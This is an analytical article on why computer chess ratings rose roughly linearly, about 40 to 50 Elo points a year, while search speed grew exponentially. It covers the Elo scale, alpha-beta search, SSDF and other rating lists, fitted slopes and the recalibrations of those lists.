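# The steady linear rise of computer chess ratings and its link to computing power

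## Chess ratings, search programs and the claim of steady progress

Computer chess dates from 1950, when the mathematician Claude Shannon published a paper on how a computer might choose its moves. By 1957 Alex Bernstein's program could play a complete game on an IBM 704 mainframe. Chess players already had numerical ratings of playing strength, and researchers soon began to rate programs on the same scale. The best program's rating then rose at what looks like a steady pace for some sixty years, while computer speed grew exponentially, by a roughly constant percentage each year.

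The usual claim is that the best chess program gained about 40 to 50 rating points a year, rising from novice strength in the late 1950s to roughly 700 points above the best human by about 2020. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the gain at around 50 points a year over four decades. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found a gain of 37.6 points a year between 1957 and 2019, while the programs' computing power grew by 38% a year.

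The end points alone give a similar result. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts from a rating of about 800 for a 1957 program and ends with 3558 for the top engine of July 2020, a gain of 2,758 points in 63 years, or about 44 a year. The starting figure is uncertain because it comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose sources AI Impacts could not find. Other estimates for programs of the 1950s and 1960s run as high as 1200, and starting from 1200 lowers the average to about 37 points a year.

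Observers also differ on the shape of the rise. Prost (2012), in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*, called the slope "strikingly linear" in a compilation of engine ratings from 1963 to 2011. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, rated the major computer events of 1978 to 2015 by the quality of the moves and concluded that the gains flatten out over time, though his error bars are wide and his method distinguishes less finely between ratings above 3000. The meaning of both claims depends on how a rating point is defined.

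### The Elo scale

The physicist Arpad Elo designed the rating system that bears his name. The US Chess Federation adopted it in 1960, and FIDE, the international chess federation, followed about a decade later. The system rests on a single assumption: the difference between two players' ratings determines the share of the points that each can expect from a series of games. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by D, the player's expected score per game is

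E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

With D = 0, the formula gives one half, as it must for equal players. With D = 400, it gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%. These figures are shares of the points, so a player could score 91% over a hundred games with, for example, 91 wins and 9 losses or 82 wins and 18 draws.

FIDE's rating regulations (FIDE, 2023) use a conversion table instead of this formula. The table is based on the normal distribution and differs from the formula by about a percentage point at large rating differences.

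| Rating lead D | Odds, 10^(D/400) | Expected score by the formula | Expected score in FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 1.33 | 57% | 57% |
| 100 | 1.78 | 64% | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 | 76% | 76% |
| 400 | 10 | 91% | 92% |
| 700 | 56 | 98% | 99% |

In games between humans, favourites tend to score somewhat less than their ratings predict. In ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*, a study of tournament results, the higher-rated players took 88.2% of the points in 836 games with a rating gap of exactly 400.

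The column of odds holds the key to the word "linear". Odds here means the points a player scores divided by the points the opponent scores, E/(1 − E). Putting the formula for E into that ratio leaves 10^(D/400), and solving for D gives

D = 400 × log₁₀(odds).

A rating difference is therefore a logarithm. A more basic argument, from a course page for the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), gives the same result. If player A scores 80% against some opponent (odds of 4 to 1) and player B scores two thirds against the same opponent (odds of 2 to 1), a natural guess for the odds of A against B is the quotient, 4/2, or 2 to 1. Taking logarithms turns this division into subtraction, so each player can be given one number, and the difference between two players' numbers is enough to predict a result.

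A steady gain in rating therefore multiplies a program's odds against any fixed opponent by the same factor each year. At 50 points a year, that factor is 10^(50/400), or 1.33. Doubling the odds requires 400 × log₁₀(2), or about 120 points, which takes 2.4 years at that pace. At 40 points a year, the yearly factor is 1.26 and doubling takes three years. Over the whole span from 800 to 3558, the odds grow nearly eight-million-fold. This figure can't be measured directly, because the weaker side would never score, so it comes from chaining together many comparisons between programs of similar strength.

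Steady gains in rating produce uneven gains in match results. A program that starts at 1400 and gains 50 points a year would at first score 1% against a human master with a fixed rating of 2200. Eight years later, at 1800, it would score 9%. After another eight years it would score 50%, and after eight more, 91%, leaving little room for further gains. Someone who watched only the match results would see a long period of failure, a rapid takeover and then stagnation.

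### Whether steady Elo is really exponential progress

Some people in computer chess conclude that the straight line hides exponential progress. In *Progress over the last 18 years*, a December 2024 thread on TalkChess, a forum for engine programmers and testers, Dann Corbit argued that chess strength on the Elo scale is exponential, so that adding 1,000 points to a very strong engine is far harder than adding them to a weak one. Christopher Whittington replied that calling Elo exponential implies comparing it with some underlying "chess strength", and that nobody can define or measure such a quantity without going back to Elo. He thought Elo looked fairly linear when plotted against either time or the work that programmers put in.

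Whittington seems right that there is no agreed scale-free measure of chess skill. But if there is none, "steady" means only steady in the logarithm of the odds. It doesn't imply that programs improved by the same "amount of chess" from 2000 to 2010 as from 1990 to 2000. Grace makes the general point that progress which slows by one measure always accelerates by some other. She gives the example of chess, where repeated doublings of speed make the number of positions an engine examines grow exponentially while its rating grows linearly.

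The claim still has some content, because the rating formula does not require the logarithm of the odds to rise by equal steps each year. It could have risen faster when computers improved fastest, or levelled off near the strength of the best humans, and either would be visible in the ratings.

### How an engine chooses a move

Programmers use "engine" to mean a chess-playing program without its board display or library of opening moves. Regan divides an engine into one part that represents the position and generates the legal moves, one that evaluates positions, and one that searches ahead.

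Evaluation turns a position into a number, usually in hundredths of a pawn. In a typical scheme, a knight or bishop is worth 300 to 350, a rook about 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000. The engine then adjusts the total for factors such as pawns close to promotion, the mobility of the pieces and the safety of the king. The result can be badly wrong, for example when it includes a queen that the opponent will capture on the next move.

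Search corrects for that by playing the moves out. From the current position, the engine generates every legal move, then every reply, and so on, producing a branching tree. A ply is one move by one player, so a move by White and Black's reply make two plies. Each position the engine visits is a node. At some depth the engine stops and evaluates the positions it has reached, preferably after following any captures and checks to a quiet position. It then carries the values back up the tree to the current position, assuming that each side picks its best move. It takes the highest value when it is the engine's turn and the lowest when it is the opponent's.

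The search tree grows quickly with depth. In the simplified example of Thompson and colleagues, ten possible moves at each ply lead to 10,000 positions after four plies and a million after six. Real positions have 30 to 40 legal moves. With 35 moves at each ply, there are about 1.5 million positions after four plies and 1.8 billion after six.

Much of this work is unnecessary. Suppose the engine has found that move A leaves it at least three pawns ahead against any reply, and that the first reply it tries to move B leaves it only two pawns ahead. The opponent can choose that reply, so B is worth at most two pawns, and the engine can reject B without examining the other replies. This procedure, called alpha-beta search, returns the same move value as the full search. In the best case it visits roughly the square root of the full number of positions, or about 43,000 instead of 1.8 billion at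 six plies. The reduction depends on trying good moves first, so engines search in rounds, to depth one, then two, then three, and use each round's ranking of moves to order the next. They also store the values of positions in a table, since different sequences of moves often lead to the same position.

The effective branching factor is the factor by which the number of nodes grows when the search goes one ply deeper. It is about 35 for the full tree, and according to Regan alpha-beta with good ordering brings it down to about 6. He credits two further methods with much of the remaining improvement, to below 2:

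- Late move reductions: the engine searches only the most promising moves to full depth and gives the rest a shallower look.
- Null moves: the engine tests what happens if the side to move passes. If that side still stands well after its opponent has moved twice running, the engine can usually cut the branch short.

Unlike alpha-beta, both methods can cause errors. For example, a reduced search may miss a subtle checkmate until a much later round. In practice, the extra depth has been worth the risk.

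Computing speed is linked to playing strength because each added ply still multiplies the work, whether by six or by two. Speed in this field means nodes per second. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, examined 200 million positions per second on special-purpose chips. An ordinary desktop processor, the reference machine for one current rating list, examines 9.2 million with a modern engine, according to *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Node counts are a poor guide to the relative strength of different designs, because an engine can use its time to examine more nodes or to evaluate each one more carefully. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, strongly favoured careful evaluation.

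### Human levels and rating lists

Human ratings help in interpreting those of computers. Our World in Data's *Chess ability of the best computers* places a novice at 800 and an intermediate player at 1700. Prost puts the average club player at around 1500 and players of national standard above 2000. A player rated at least 2200 is commonly called a master, and FIDE requires 2500 for the title of grandmaster. Regan counted eleven players who had ever reached 2800, and four more have done so since. Kasparov was the first, and he peaked at 2851 in July 1999. Magnus Carlsen holds the record of 2882, which he reached in May 2014.

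Ratings at the bottom of this scale are less reliable than those at the top. FIDE publishes no rating below 1400, so the "800" given for a novice, or for the 1957 program, lies outside the official list. The human record has risen slowly. Bobby Fischer set a record of 2785 in 1972, and Carlsen's peak is 97 points higher. At the claimed pace, the best programs gained that much in two to two and a half years.

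Human players' ratings change after each event. The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* gives the standard rule as new rating = old rating + K × (A − E), where A is the actual score, E is the expected score and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. FIDE uses K = 10 for players who have reached 2400. A grandmaster rated 2500 has an expected score of 0.76 against a player rated 2300, and so gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 7.6 for a loss. The rating settles where actual and expected scores agree.

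Engines allow a cleaner procedure because a given version on a given computer does not learn or tire. Testers can have it play hundreds of games against many others and then compute the ratings that best fit all the results. They publish these ratings as a list, usually with error margins. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has done this since 1984. It plays its games on standard hardware at tournament time limits, and its list covers 155,019 games by 397 computers. Most long-term charts of computer chess ratings draw on this list, including those in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* and Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024). The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a volunteer project, instead scales its time limits to one reference computer, so an engine on a faster machine gets less time.

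Every such list determines only the differences between ratings. Adding 100 points to each entry would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the people who run the list must choose its overall level, and they sometimes change it. Grace found that all the top engines on another group's list, the Chess Engine Grand Tournament, dropped by around 200 points at the start of 2012, almost certainly because the group had adjusted its method. Because only differences count, a faster computer raises an engine's rating only if some of its opponents stay on slower ones. One participant in Banks's thread pointed out that if every engine gets the same upgrade, the ratings may not change at all.

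Engine ratings and human ratings use the same formula, but engines and people have rarely played each other. Regan puts the total for all notable human-computer matches under tournament conditions, over about forty years, in the low hundreds of games. A rating such as 3558 therefore describes an engine's results against other engines quite precisely, but its distance from Carlsen's 2882 is only approximate.

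## Assembling the rating record and fitting a line to it

Nobody has rated chess programs on a single scale from the 1950s to the present, so anyone who wants to fit a line to sixty years of ratings has to assemble the record first. That means deciding whether to follow the best program or a typical one, whether to let its hardware improve, whether to count games against people or against other engines, and whether to join several rating lists together. The published slopes range from about 38 to about 54 points a year, and much of that spread seems to come from these choices.

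### The Swedish list

SSDF's list is the longest-running. According to *SSDF* (2012), a short guide to the list, the group began in 1979 around a computer chess magazine called PLY, and in 1984 it became a formal association and printed its first public rating list. Members tested programs at home on their own computers, at 40 moves in two hours and then 20 moves an hour, and SSDF excluded faster games from the list. Each program ran on a separate machine with its own library of opening moves. SSDF also tested dedicated chess computers, the self-contained machines that led the list in the 1980s, so its ratings connect them with later PC programs. It discontinued the list at the end of 2023.

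An entry from April 1995 shows how game results become a rating. Genius 3.0, running on a 90 MHz Pentium, scored 72% in 226 games against opponents with an average rating of 2277. By the Elo formula, a 72% score corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.72/0.28), or 164 points, which puts Genius at 2441, two points above the 2439 that SSDF printed.

The margin of error follows from the same formula. Leaving draws aside, a score E over n games has a standard error of √(E(1 − E)/n), and one rating point changes the expected score by E(1 − E) × ln(10)/400. Dividing the first by the second, and multiplying by 1.96 for a 95% margin, gives roughly

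margin = 340 / √(n × E × (1 − E)).

For Genius 3.0 that is 50 points either way. SSDF printed +52 and −47.

The table below lists SSDF's leader at the end of selected years. The ratings come from a table of year-end leaders that volunteers compiled, and Grace and AI Impacts also used that table. The last column shows each rating's distance from a straight line fitted to all the year-end leaders from 1984 to 2023.

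| End of | Leading program | Computer | Rating | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 6502, 4 MHz | 1631 | −156 |
| 1985 | Mephisto Amsterdam | 68000, 12 MHz | 1827 | −11 |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 68030, 36 MHz | 2138 | +49 |
| 1993 | Mephisto Genius 2.0 | 486, 50–66 MHz | 2235 | −5 |
| 1996 | Rebel 8.0 | Pentium, 90 MHz | 2337 | −54 |
| 1999 | Chess Tiger 12.0 | K6-2, 450 MHz | 2594 | +52 |
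| 2002 | Deep Fritz 7.0 | Athlon, 1200 MHz | 2759 | +66 |
| 2005 | Shredder 9.0 | Athlon, 1200 MHz | 2808 | −36 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | Athlon, 1200 MHz | 2935 | −10 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | Q6600, four cores, 2.4 GHz | 3238 | +243 |
| 2011 | Deep Rybka 4 | Q6600, four cores, 2.4 GHz | 3216 | +70 |
| 2014 | Komodo 7.0 | Q6600, four cores, 2.4 GHz | 3295 | −2 |
| 2017 | Komodo 11.01 | Ryzen 7 1800X, eight cores, 3.6 GHz | 3406 | −42 |
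| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | Ryzen 7 1800X, eight cores, 3.6 GHz | 3573 | −26 |
| 2023 | Lc0 0.26.3 | 3060 Ti graphics card | 3586 | −164 |

The fitted line uses ordinary least squares, the standard method, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared misses. If t is the year, R the rating, and t̄ and R̄ their averages, the slope is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(R − R̄) / Σ(t − t̄)².

The full table has 39 year-end ratings, with none for 1994. The two sums are 263,562 and 5,237, and dividing the first by the second gives a slope of 50.3 points a year. The line passes through 2794 at the end of 2004.

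### How closely the points keep to the line

The line accounts for 98% of the variance in the ratings, but a series that climbs for forty years will score highly on that measure even if its path bends. The typical error is a better guide to how well the line fits, and over the whole record it is 77 points, or about a year and a half of progress. For a line fitted only to the ratings from 1985 to 2007, the typical error falls to 36 points and the slope is 52 points per year.

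Gains in single years are much less regular. The table gives 37 changes from one year-end to the next, and only five of them are gains of between 40 and 50 points. The median gain was 34 points, but a few large gains, especially the 303 points of 2008, raise the average to 50. The top rating fell slightly in four of the years. So the claim of a steady pace holds over periods of five or ten years, but not for single years.

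The ratings also tend to stay on the same side of the line for several years. Every leader from 2008 to 2012 is above the line, and every leader from 2019 to 2023 is below it, by a larger margin each year. Ratings in neighbouring years are therefore not independent tests of the trend, and an error margin for the slope that assumes they are will be too narrow.

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the ratings of the leading programs from 1984 to 2018, assuming that ratings rise in a straight line. It found one jump, in 2008, equal to about four years of progress at the usual rate. It described the rest of the record as very regular, which seems fair.

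The last few points are less reliable. *The SSDF Rating List 2020-07-11* (2020) covers 153,481 games by 391 computers, and SSDF's later total is only slightly larger, at 155,019 games and 397 computers. The same version of Lc0 led at the end of both 2022 and 2023. The ratings may look flat at the end partly because SSDF tested so few new computers.

### The best program or a typical one

A chart of year-end leaders follows the best program that SSDF tested. The top rating on any list of estimates tends to be a little too high, because a program with a run of good results is more likely to come first, and further games then tend to lower its rating. ChessBase's *the first che program to break 2800* lists Shredder 7.04 at 2810 on its first appearance, but the year-end table has the same program on the same machine at 2791. ChessUSA's *SSDF Comments* lists Shredder 9.0 at 2821 after 704 games,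 and its rating was 2808 at the end of the year. Both falls are within the margin of error, and they hardly affect the slope, because if every leader is 10 to 20 points too high, the whole line moves up without tilting.

The average rating of the whole list would be a poor measure of progress because it depends on where the testers set the list's overall level and includes every old machine they keep. An average of only newly tested programs would leave out the old machines, but it would fall whenever many weak newcomers arrived.

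Thompson and colleagues fitted their line through individual programs, including some that were not the best of their day, so it comes closer to following a typical program. If the proportions of strong and weak programs stay the same throughout, including the weaker ones lowers the line without changing its slope. If weaker programs make up a larger share in later years, the slope is lower than that of the best programs.

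### The hardware of each year or a fixed machine

SSDF moved its tests to faster computers every few years, so its leaders benefited from both better programs and better machines. Thoralf Karlsson, SSDF's chairman at the time, reported in the July 2002 list that several programs had become 50 to 100 points stronger in almost three years when tested on the same machine (ChessBase, *fritz tops the computer lists again*, 2002). That is roughly 17 to 35 points a year. The top year-end rating rose 165 points between 1999 and 2002, or 55 a year, helped by a move from a 450 MHz processor to a 1200 MHz one.

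The full table of leaders shows a similar pattern over a longer period. From 1998 to 2021, the top rating rose by 1,118 points, and SSDF changed its main test machine four times. The leader gained 579 points in the four years with a change and 539 in the other 19 years, or about 28 a year. New programs also arrived in the years with a change, so the 579 points don't measure the hardware's contribution alone. Still, the slope on a single machine would probably have been well below 50 points a year over the whole period.

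CCRL comes closer to a fixed hardware standard. Grace notes that it scaled its time limits to an Athlon 64 X2 3800+ until January 2007 and to the faster 4600+ after that. This single change matters little compared with SSDF's upgrades.

A third option is to follow the best program on any computer, whatever the cost. This makes the early ratings much higher. Grace puts the best programs of 1980 at around 2000, while SSDF's leaders, which ran on machines that hobbyists could buy, did not pass 2000 until 1989. The rise from 2000 in 1980 to 3558 in July 2020 is a gain of 39 points a year. SSDF's line is steeper partly because cheap computers began far behind the best ones and then caught up.

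### Human opponents or other engines

Games against people place a program on the human rating scale, but there are few of them. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, a score of 58%, which implies a rating 58 points above his. Three of the six games were draws, which narrows the margin of error somewhat, but it is still about 200 points either way. An error of 200 points at one end of a 62-year record changes the slope between its first and last points by about 3 points a year.

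Engines can play thousands of games against each other, which reduces the random error in their ratings, but these games may exaggerate the rating gaps between them. In *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, a May 2000 post on a computer chess forum, Tomic (2000) argued that SSDF rated the top programs too high and the bottom ones too low compared with human players. He attributed this to the programs sharing the same main strengths, such as short-range tactics and tuned opening libraries. A small advantage in one of these strengths would decide more games against another program than against a human with different strengths.

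If Tomic is right, the rating scale is stretched, which makes the line steeper. Subtracting a constant from every rating can't repair this, because it shifts the line without changing its slope.

Estimates of the stretch are rough. A contributor to the TalkChess thread *Vintage .... Rating List Winboard from June 1999 (16:42)* (2020) thought that engine lists exaggerate differences by a factor of about 1.5 between 2600 and 3500. SSDF's leader rose from 2607 in 2000 to 3573 in 2020. If the same factor applied to SSDF, that 966-point gain would shrink to 644, and the end-point slope since 1984 would drop from 54 to 45 points a year. But the factor is one forum member's estimate for a different list. He also found the opposite effect between 1900 and 2600, where human ratings seemed more spread out than CCRL's, and was unsure how to interpret it. The distortion could be as large as the differences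 between the published slopes.

In 2003, SSDF's list was based on some 90,000 games between computers. ChessBase's *Computers vs computers and humans* (2003) introduces the statistician Jeff Sonas's attempt to judge the programs' true strength from recent tournaments with human players. Sonas also charted SSDF's ratings over time. Grace reprints his chart and found it a little bumpier than the year-end table.

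### Records that reach back before 1984

The SSDF list begins 27 years after Bernstein's program, so extending the line back to the early years requires other sources. Three compilations have shaped most discussion of those years.

- **Coles (1994).** L. Stephen Coles published a chart of early chess programs in the magazine Dr. Dobb's. He calculated that the best computer's rating had risen by roughly 40 points a year since 1960.
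- **Moravec and Muehlhauser (2011).** Luke Muehlhauser assembled ratings of well-known programs from 1965 to 2008. He took most of the points up to Deep Blue from Moravec's book *Robot*, three from a Computer Museum report, and the rest from SSDF's year-end leaders. He left out a few entries to avoid clutter and stated that they were not outliers.
- **Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022).** Their record runs from Bernstein's program in 1957 to Komodo 13.1 at the World Computer Chess Championship of 2019.

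Muehlhauser's chart includes special-purpose machines such as Deep Blue up to 1997, but from 2000 it consists of commercial programs on home computers. SSDF rated the first of these, Fritz 6.0, at 2607, well below the rating of the champion Deep Blue had already beaten. The switch therefore lowers the line around 2000. Ending the chart in 2008 has the opposite effect, because ratings jumped that year. For SSDF's top-rated programs alone, stopping at the end of 2008 instead of 2007 raises the average gain since 1984 from 57 to 67 points a year.

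Thompson and colleagues gathered their data from books, research papers, tournament reports, magazine articles and community databases. Their sources include Moravec's *Robot*, Regan's study and CCRL. For the years up to 2006, they used matches between computers and humans. From then on they used the World Computer Chess Championship, where computers play each other, because programs had become too strong for games against humans to be informative. The change makes sense, but a championship includes only the engines whose authors enter them. The last program in the dataset is a version of Komodo, while Stockfish 10 led SSDF's rating list at the end of 2019.

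Any join between two scales can put a false step into the record. Suppose the ratings are evenly spaced over T years, and that every rating after a fraction f of the record is h points too high. The fitted slope is then too high by

6 × f × (1 − f) × h / T.

The error is largest, at 1.5 × h/T, when the step falls in the middle of the record. Thompson and colleagues changed their type of opponent after 49 of 62 years, so f is 0.79. If the engine-only ratings were 100 points too high compared with the earlier ones, the slope would be too high by about 1.6 points a year. The long record limits this error. The same step in the middle of a ten-year record would add 15 points a year.

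Mixing national scales creates the same problem. The person who circulated SSDF's April 1995 list online told readers to add 180 points to get the equivalent US rating. An uncorrected chart that used US ratings for early American programs and SSDF ratings for later ones would therefore contain a false drop of about 180 points.

Agreement between the charts of the later years is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them contain the same numbers. Grace, AI Impacts and Muehlhauser all used the table of SSDF leaders, and Sonas's chart also appears to use SSDF data. Our World in Data's staff read the ratings for 1985 to 2019 by hand from a Chess.com video that relied on SSDF, then added the later years from SSDF's own lists. An error in SSDF's scale would therefore appear in all five charts.

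### Why the published slopes differ

| Record | Years | What it follows | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | 1957–2019 | individual programs, with human opponents up to 2006 | 37.6 |
| Coles | 1960–1994 | best program | about 40 |
| Grace, from SSDF's leaders | 1985–2007 | best program on home computers | about 50 |
| Line fitted to SSDF's leaders | 1984–2023 | best program on home computers | 50.3 |
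| End points, 1631 to 3558 | 1984–2020 | SSDF's first leader and the top engine of July 2020 | 53.5 |

The last row uses only two ratings, 1631 and 3558. They differ by 1,927 points, or 53.5 a year over 36 years. This method is easy to check but gives great weight to the first point, and SSDF's leader gained 196 points in the list's first year. Starting from the 1985 rating of 1827 lowers the figure to 49.5. A fitted line spreads the weight over all the years, so it stays near 50 even with the low 1984 rating included.

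The remaining gap, between about 40 and about 50, is mainly between records that begin around 1960 and those that begin with SSDF. The late start of cheap hardware explains a good part of it, as does the uncertain level of the first programs, since a higher starting rating flattens the line. Thompson and colleagues also include programs that were not the best of their day, and they rely on human opponents for most of the period, which avoids any stretch in engine-only ratings up to 2006. Determining how much each of these contributes would require re-rating the old programs on one scale.

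Ratings have risen by about 40 points a year since 1960, and by about 50 a year on SSDF's list. For most purposes, the evidence doesn't justify more precise figures, and any decimal places in these slopes come only from the arithmetic.

### When the scale itself moves

Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* records several times when SSDF shifted all its ratings at once to keep its list in line with human ratings. SSDF lowered them by 49 points in 1985 and another 23 soon after, by 17 to 22 in 1986, about 3 in 1987, about 18 in 1988 and about 70 in 1989. On 4 August 2000 it subtracted another 100 because the top programs were rated too high relative to humans. The cuts total about 280 points, more than five years of progress at the usual pace.

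Because of these cuts, copying each rating as SSDF first printed it would mix several scales in the table of leaders. The table evidently gives the ratings of the 1990s on the scale that SSDF adopted in 2000. SSDF's list of December 1996 has Rebel 6.0 at 2415, yet the table has a newer version, Rebel 8.0, leading at the end of that year with only 2337. Similarly, Genius 3.0 had 2439 in April 1995, while the table's leader for the end of 1995 has 2306. Subtracting the 100 points that SSDF cut in August 2000 brings Rebel 6.0 down to 2315, just below its successor, and Genius 3.0 down to 2339, which is 33 points above the table's leader and within the margin of error.

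The compilers probably did the same for the 1980s. The Mephisto Amsterdam leads with the same rating, 1827, at the end of both 1985 and 1986, even though SSDF lowered its whole list by about 20 points in 1986. The ratings would match if both entries came from a single later list.

Restating the old ratings in this way is correct, but anyone who adds an old list to the table as originally printed will understate the gain. Between 1995 and 2023, when the rating reached 3586, the gain appears to be 41 points a year if measured from the 2439 printed in 1995, but it is 46 from the restated 2306. Over the whole record, omitting the 100-point correction to ratings before August 2000 would lower the fitted slope from 50.3 to about 46.8 points a year.

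The 200-point drop on the Chess Engine Grand Tournament list in 2012 can't have been a real loss of strength, as Grace points out, since every program available in 2011 was still available. An equally large rise at the end of 2008 was probably real, because CCRL and SSDF also recorded a rise then, so the drop was probably not a correction of it. In a record only six years long, a false fall of 200 points lowers the end-point slope by 33 points a year. CCRL's chart also has some jumps in its last years, which Graham Banks of CCRL attributed to the group's experiments with its rating method.

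Ratings also drift without any decision by the testers. In the SSDF list from January 2003, reproduced in ChessBase's *Fritz comes second, just behind Deep Fritz*, a version of Chess Tiger on a Palm handheld computer had a rating of 2100 from 100 games. In a later list that year, its rating was 2101, still from 100 games, because its opponents had played more games and their average rating had risen by a point.

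The drift accumulates over longer periods. Deep Rybka 3 led the list for three years on the same machine, with ratings of 3238, then 3232, then 3227. Grace observed that the top SSDF ratings after 2008 fell about as often as they rose, which makes little sense as a record of the best available play, because the older programs were still available. One remedy is to carry forward the highest rating reached so far, but this also preserves ratings that were too high by chance. Recomputing all the years from a single late list is better, provided that the testers have played enough games to link the old programs to the new ones.

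Some testers no longer try to match the human scale. The site Stefan Pohl Computer Chess, which rates new versions of Stockfish, sets Stockfish 19 at 3905 by hand and calls its unit "Celo", for computer Elo. Pohl's reason is that no human or realistic Elo figures exist for engines of superhuman strength. SSDF and Pohl set their levels separately, so joining his figure to SSDF's final 3586 would not show how much the engines' play had improved. It would give a rise of 319 points in about three years, twice the usual pace.

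## Why exponential computing power gives linear gains in rating

Each year, ratings rose by roughly the same number of points while computers sped up by roughly the same percentage. Prost's explanation is that the number of positions to search grows exponentially with depth, so exponentially faster computers add depth at a steady rate. If each extra ply is worth about 200 points, the rating also climbs steadily. This argument can be used to calculate the slope of the line, but the best-known figures from the early 1980s give a slope that is too high.

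### From nodes to rating points

The time an engine spends on a search is roughly proportional to the nodes it visits, and Chessprogramming wiki gives their growth as the effective branching factor raised to the power of the search depth. If b is the effective branching factor and d the depth in plies, the number of nodes is about

N = c × b^d.

The constant c allows for extra work such as following captures to a quiet position. Taking logarithms and solving for the depth gives

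d = (log N − log c) / log b.

Now suppose that each extra ply adds k rating points, whatever the depth. The rating is then

R = constant + k × log N / log b.

Doubling N adds log 2 to log N, so it always adds the same number of points, k × log 2 / log b. This is the gain per doubling. If N doubles every T years, the rating rises each year by

k × log 2 / (T × log b).

This expression doesn't depend on the year or the rating already reached, so the graph is a straight line. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter because it cancels.

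The table below gives an example with b = 5.5, k = 250 and, for simplicity, c = 1. The engine has three minutes per move, the average under SSDF's time control of 40 moves in two hours.

| Positions per second | Positions in three minutes | Depth in plies | Rating gain over the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 180,000 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 million | 8.4 | 338 |
| 100,000 | 18 million | 9.8 | 675 |
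| 1,000,000 | 180 million | 11.2 | 1,013 |

Each tenfold increase in speed adds 1.35 plies to the search depth and 338 points to the rating. Going from 100,000 to 1,000,000 positions per second therefore raises the rating as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, even though the increase in speed is 100 times as large.

Exponential growth in computing power gives linear gains in rating partly because an Elo rating difference is already a logarithm of the odds. Larry Kaufman, who has worked on the engine Komodo, made this point in *The future of computer chess*, a TalkChess thread, in November 2025. He suggested that the ratio of two engines' scores depends on the ratio of their speeds, perhaps raised to some power, and guessed that the relation was close to direct proportion. Under the Elo formula, if each doubling of speed adds g points, an engine that runs s times as fast as its twin has odds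 of s^(g/120). Direct proportion would need 120 points per doubling. At 100 points, the power is 0.83, and a tenfold speed advantage gives odds of about 6.8 to 1.

### The figures of the early 1980s

The value of b for an alpha-beta search comes from the number of legal moves. If every position has m moves and the engine always tries the best one first, an n-ply search must examine 2 × m^(n/2) − 1 final positions when n is even and m^((n+1)/2) + m^((n−1)/2) − 1 when n is odd. The Chessprogramming wiki credits Michael Levin with these formulas in 1961. With 35 moves per position, the search examines 2,449 final positions at four plies, 44,099 at five and 85,749 at six.

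The work grows unevenly with depth. The fifth ply multiplies it by 18 and the sixth by less than 2. Together they multiply it by 35, an average factor of √35, or about 5.9, per ply. A single value of b is therefore an average over odd and even depths. In real programs, imperfect move ordering raises b and reusing stored positions lowers it.

Monroe Newborn, a computer scientist who wrote several books on computer chess, suggested that doubling the speed of a brute-force program, one that examines every move to a fixed depth, would add 100 rating points. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle (and is not the Thompson of the 2022 study), used the same figure. With a branching factor of 5.5, searching one ply deeper takes log 5.5 / log 2, or 2.46, doublings of speed, so 100 points per doubling implies about 250 points per ply. Dividing 250 by 2.46 gives 102 points per doubling, but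 this checks only the arithmetic, since the 250 was derived from the 100.

Grace cites different figures from a 1991 book by David Levy and Newborn. They estimated that searching one more ply takes a sixfold increase in speed, and they reported a gain of about 200 points per ply from matches that Thompson had arranged between versions of Belle. A factor of six is 2.58 doublings, and 200 / 2.58 gives 77 points per doubling. The two branching factors, 5.5 and 6, require almost the same number of doublings per ply, so nearly all of the gap between 102 and 77 comes from the rating gain per ply, which is much harder to establish than the required speedup.

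### How fast chess computers sped up

The remaining quantity is T, the doubling time. Thompson and colleagues collected search speeds for 43 programs and fitted a line to the logarithm of positions per second. The slope was 0.14 a year in base-10 logarithms, with a standard error of 0.01. Since 10^0.14 is 1.38, speed grew by 38% a year. That is about 0.46 doublings a year, or one doubling every two years and two months. (The paper gives the total rise between 1957 and 2019 as 10^8-fold in one place and 140-fold in another. Growth of 38% a year for 62 years comes to a factor of nearly 500 million, which fits the first figure to within an order of magnitude. A 140-fold rise would mean only 8% a year.)

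Individual programs scatter widely around this trend, typically missing it by 0.8 in the logarithm, a factor of about six in either direction. Part of the scatter arises because the cost of the computers used for chess peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997 and then fell. Before the Kasparov matches, bigger budgets as well as cheaper chips increased chess speeds. Afterwards, shrinking budgets limited them.

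Positions per second is also an imperfect measure of hardware, because a program that evaluates each position more carefully searches fewer of them per second on the same computer. The 38% is therefore the growth rate of search speed, which the formula needs, but computers themselves may have improved at a different rate.

### A prediction that is too high

At 100 points per doubling, 0.46 doublings a year should add 46 points a year, but Thompson and colleagues found that ratings in the same dataset rose by only 37.6 points a year. Uncertainty in the growth rate doesn't explain the whole difference, because lowering the slope by one standard error, to 0.13, still gives 43 points a year.

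The predicted rise of 46 points a year includes only the gains from running programs faster. Better evaluation, move ordering and pruning should have added more. If speed alone added 46 points a year and ratings rose by only 37.6, software changes must have made programs about 8 points weaker each year, which is implausible. The rule of 100 points per doubling must therefore overestimate the gain over at least part of the range.

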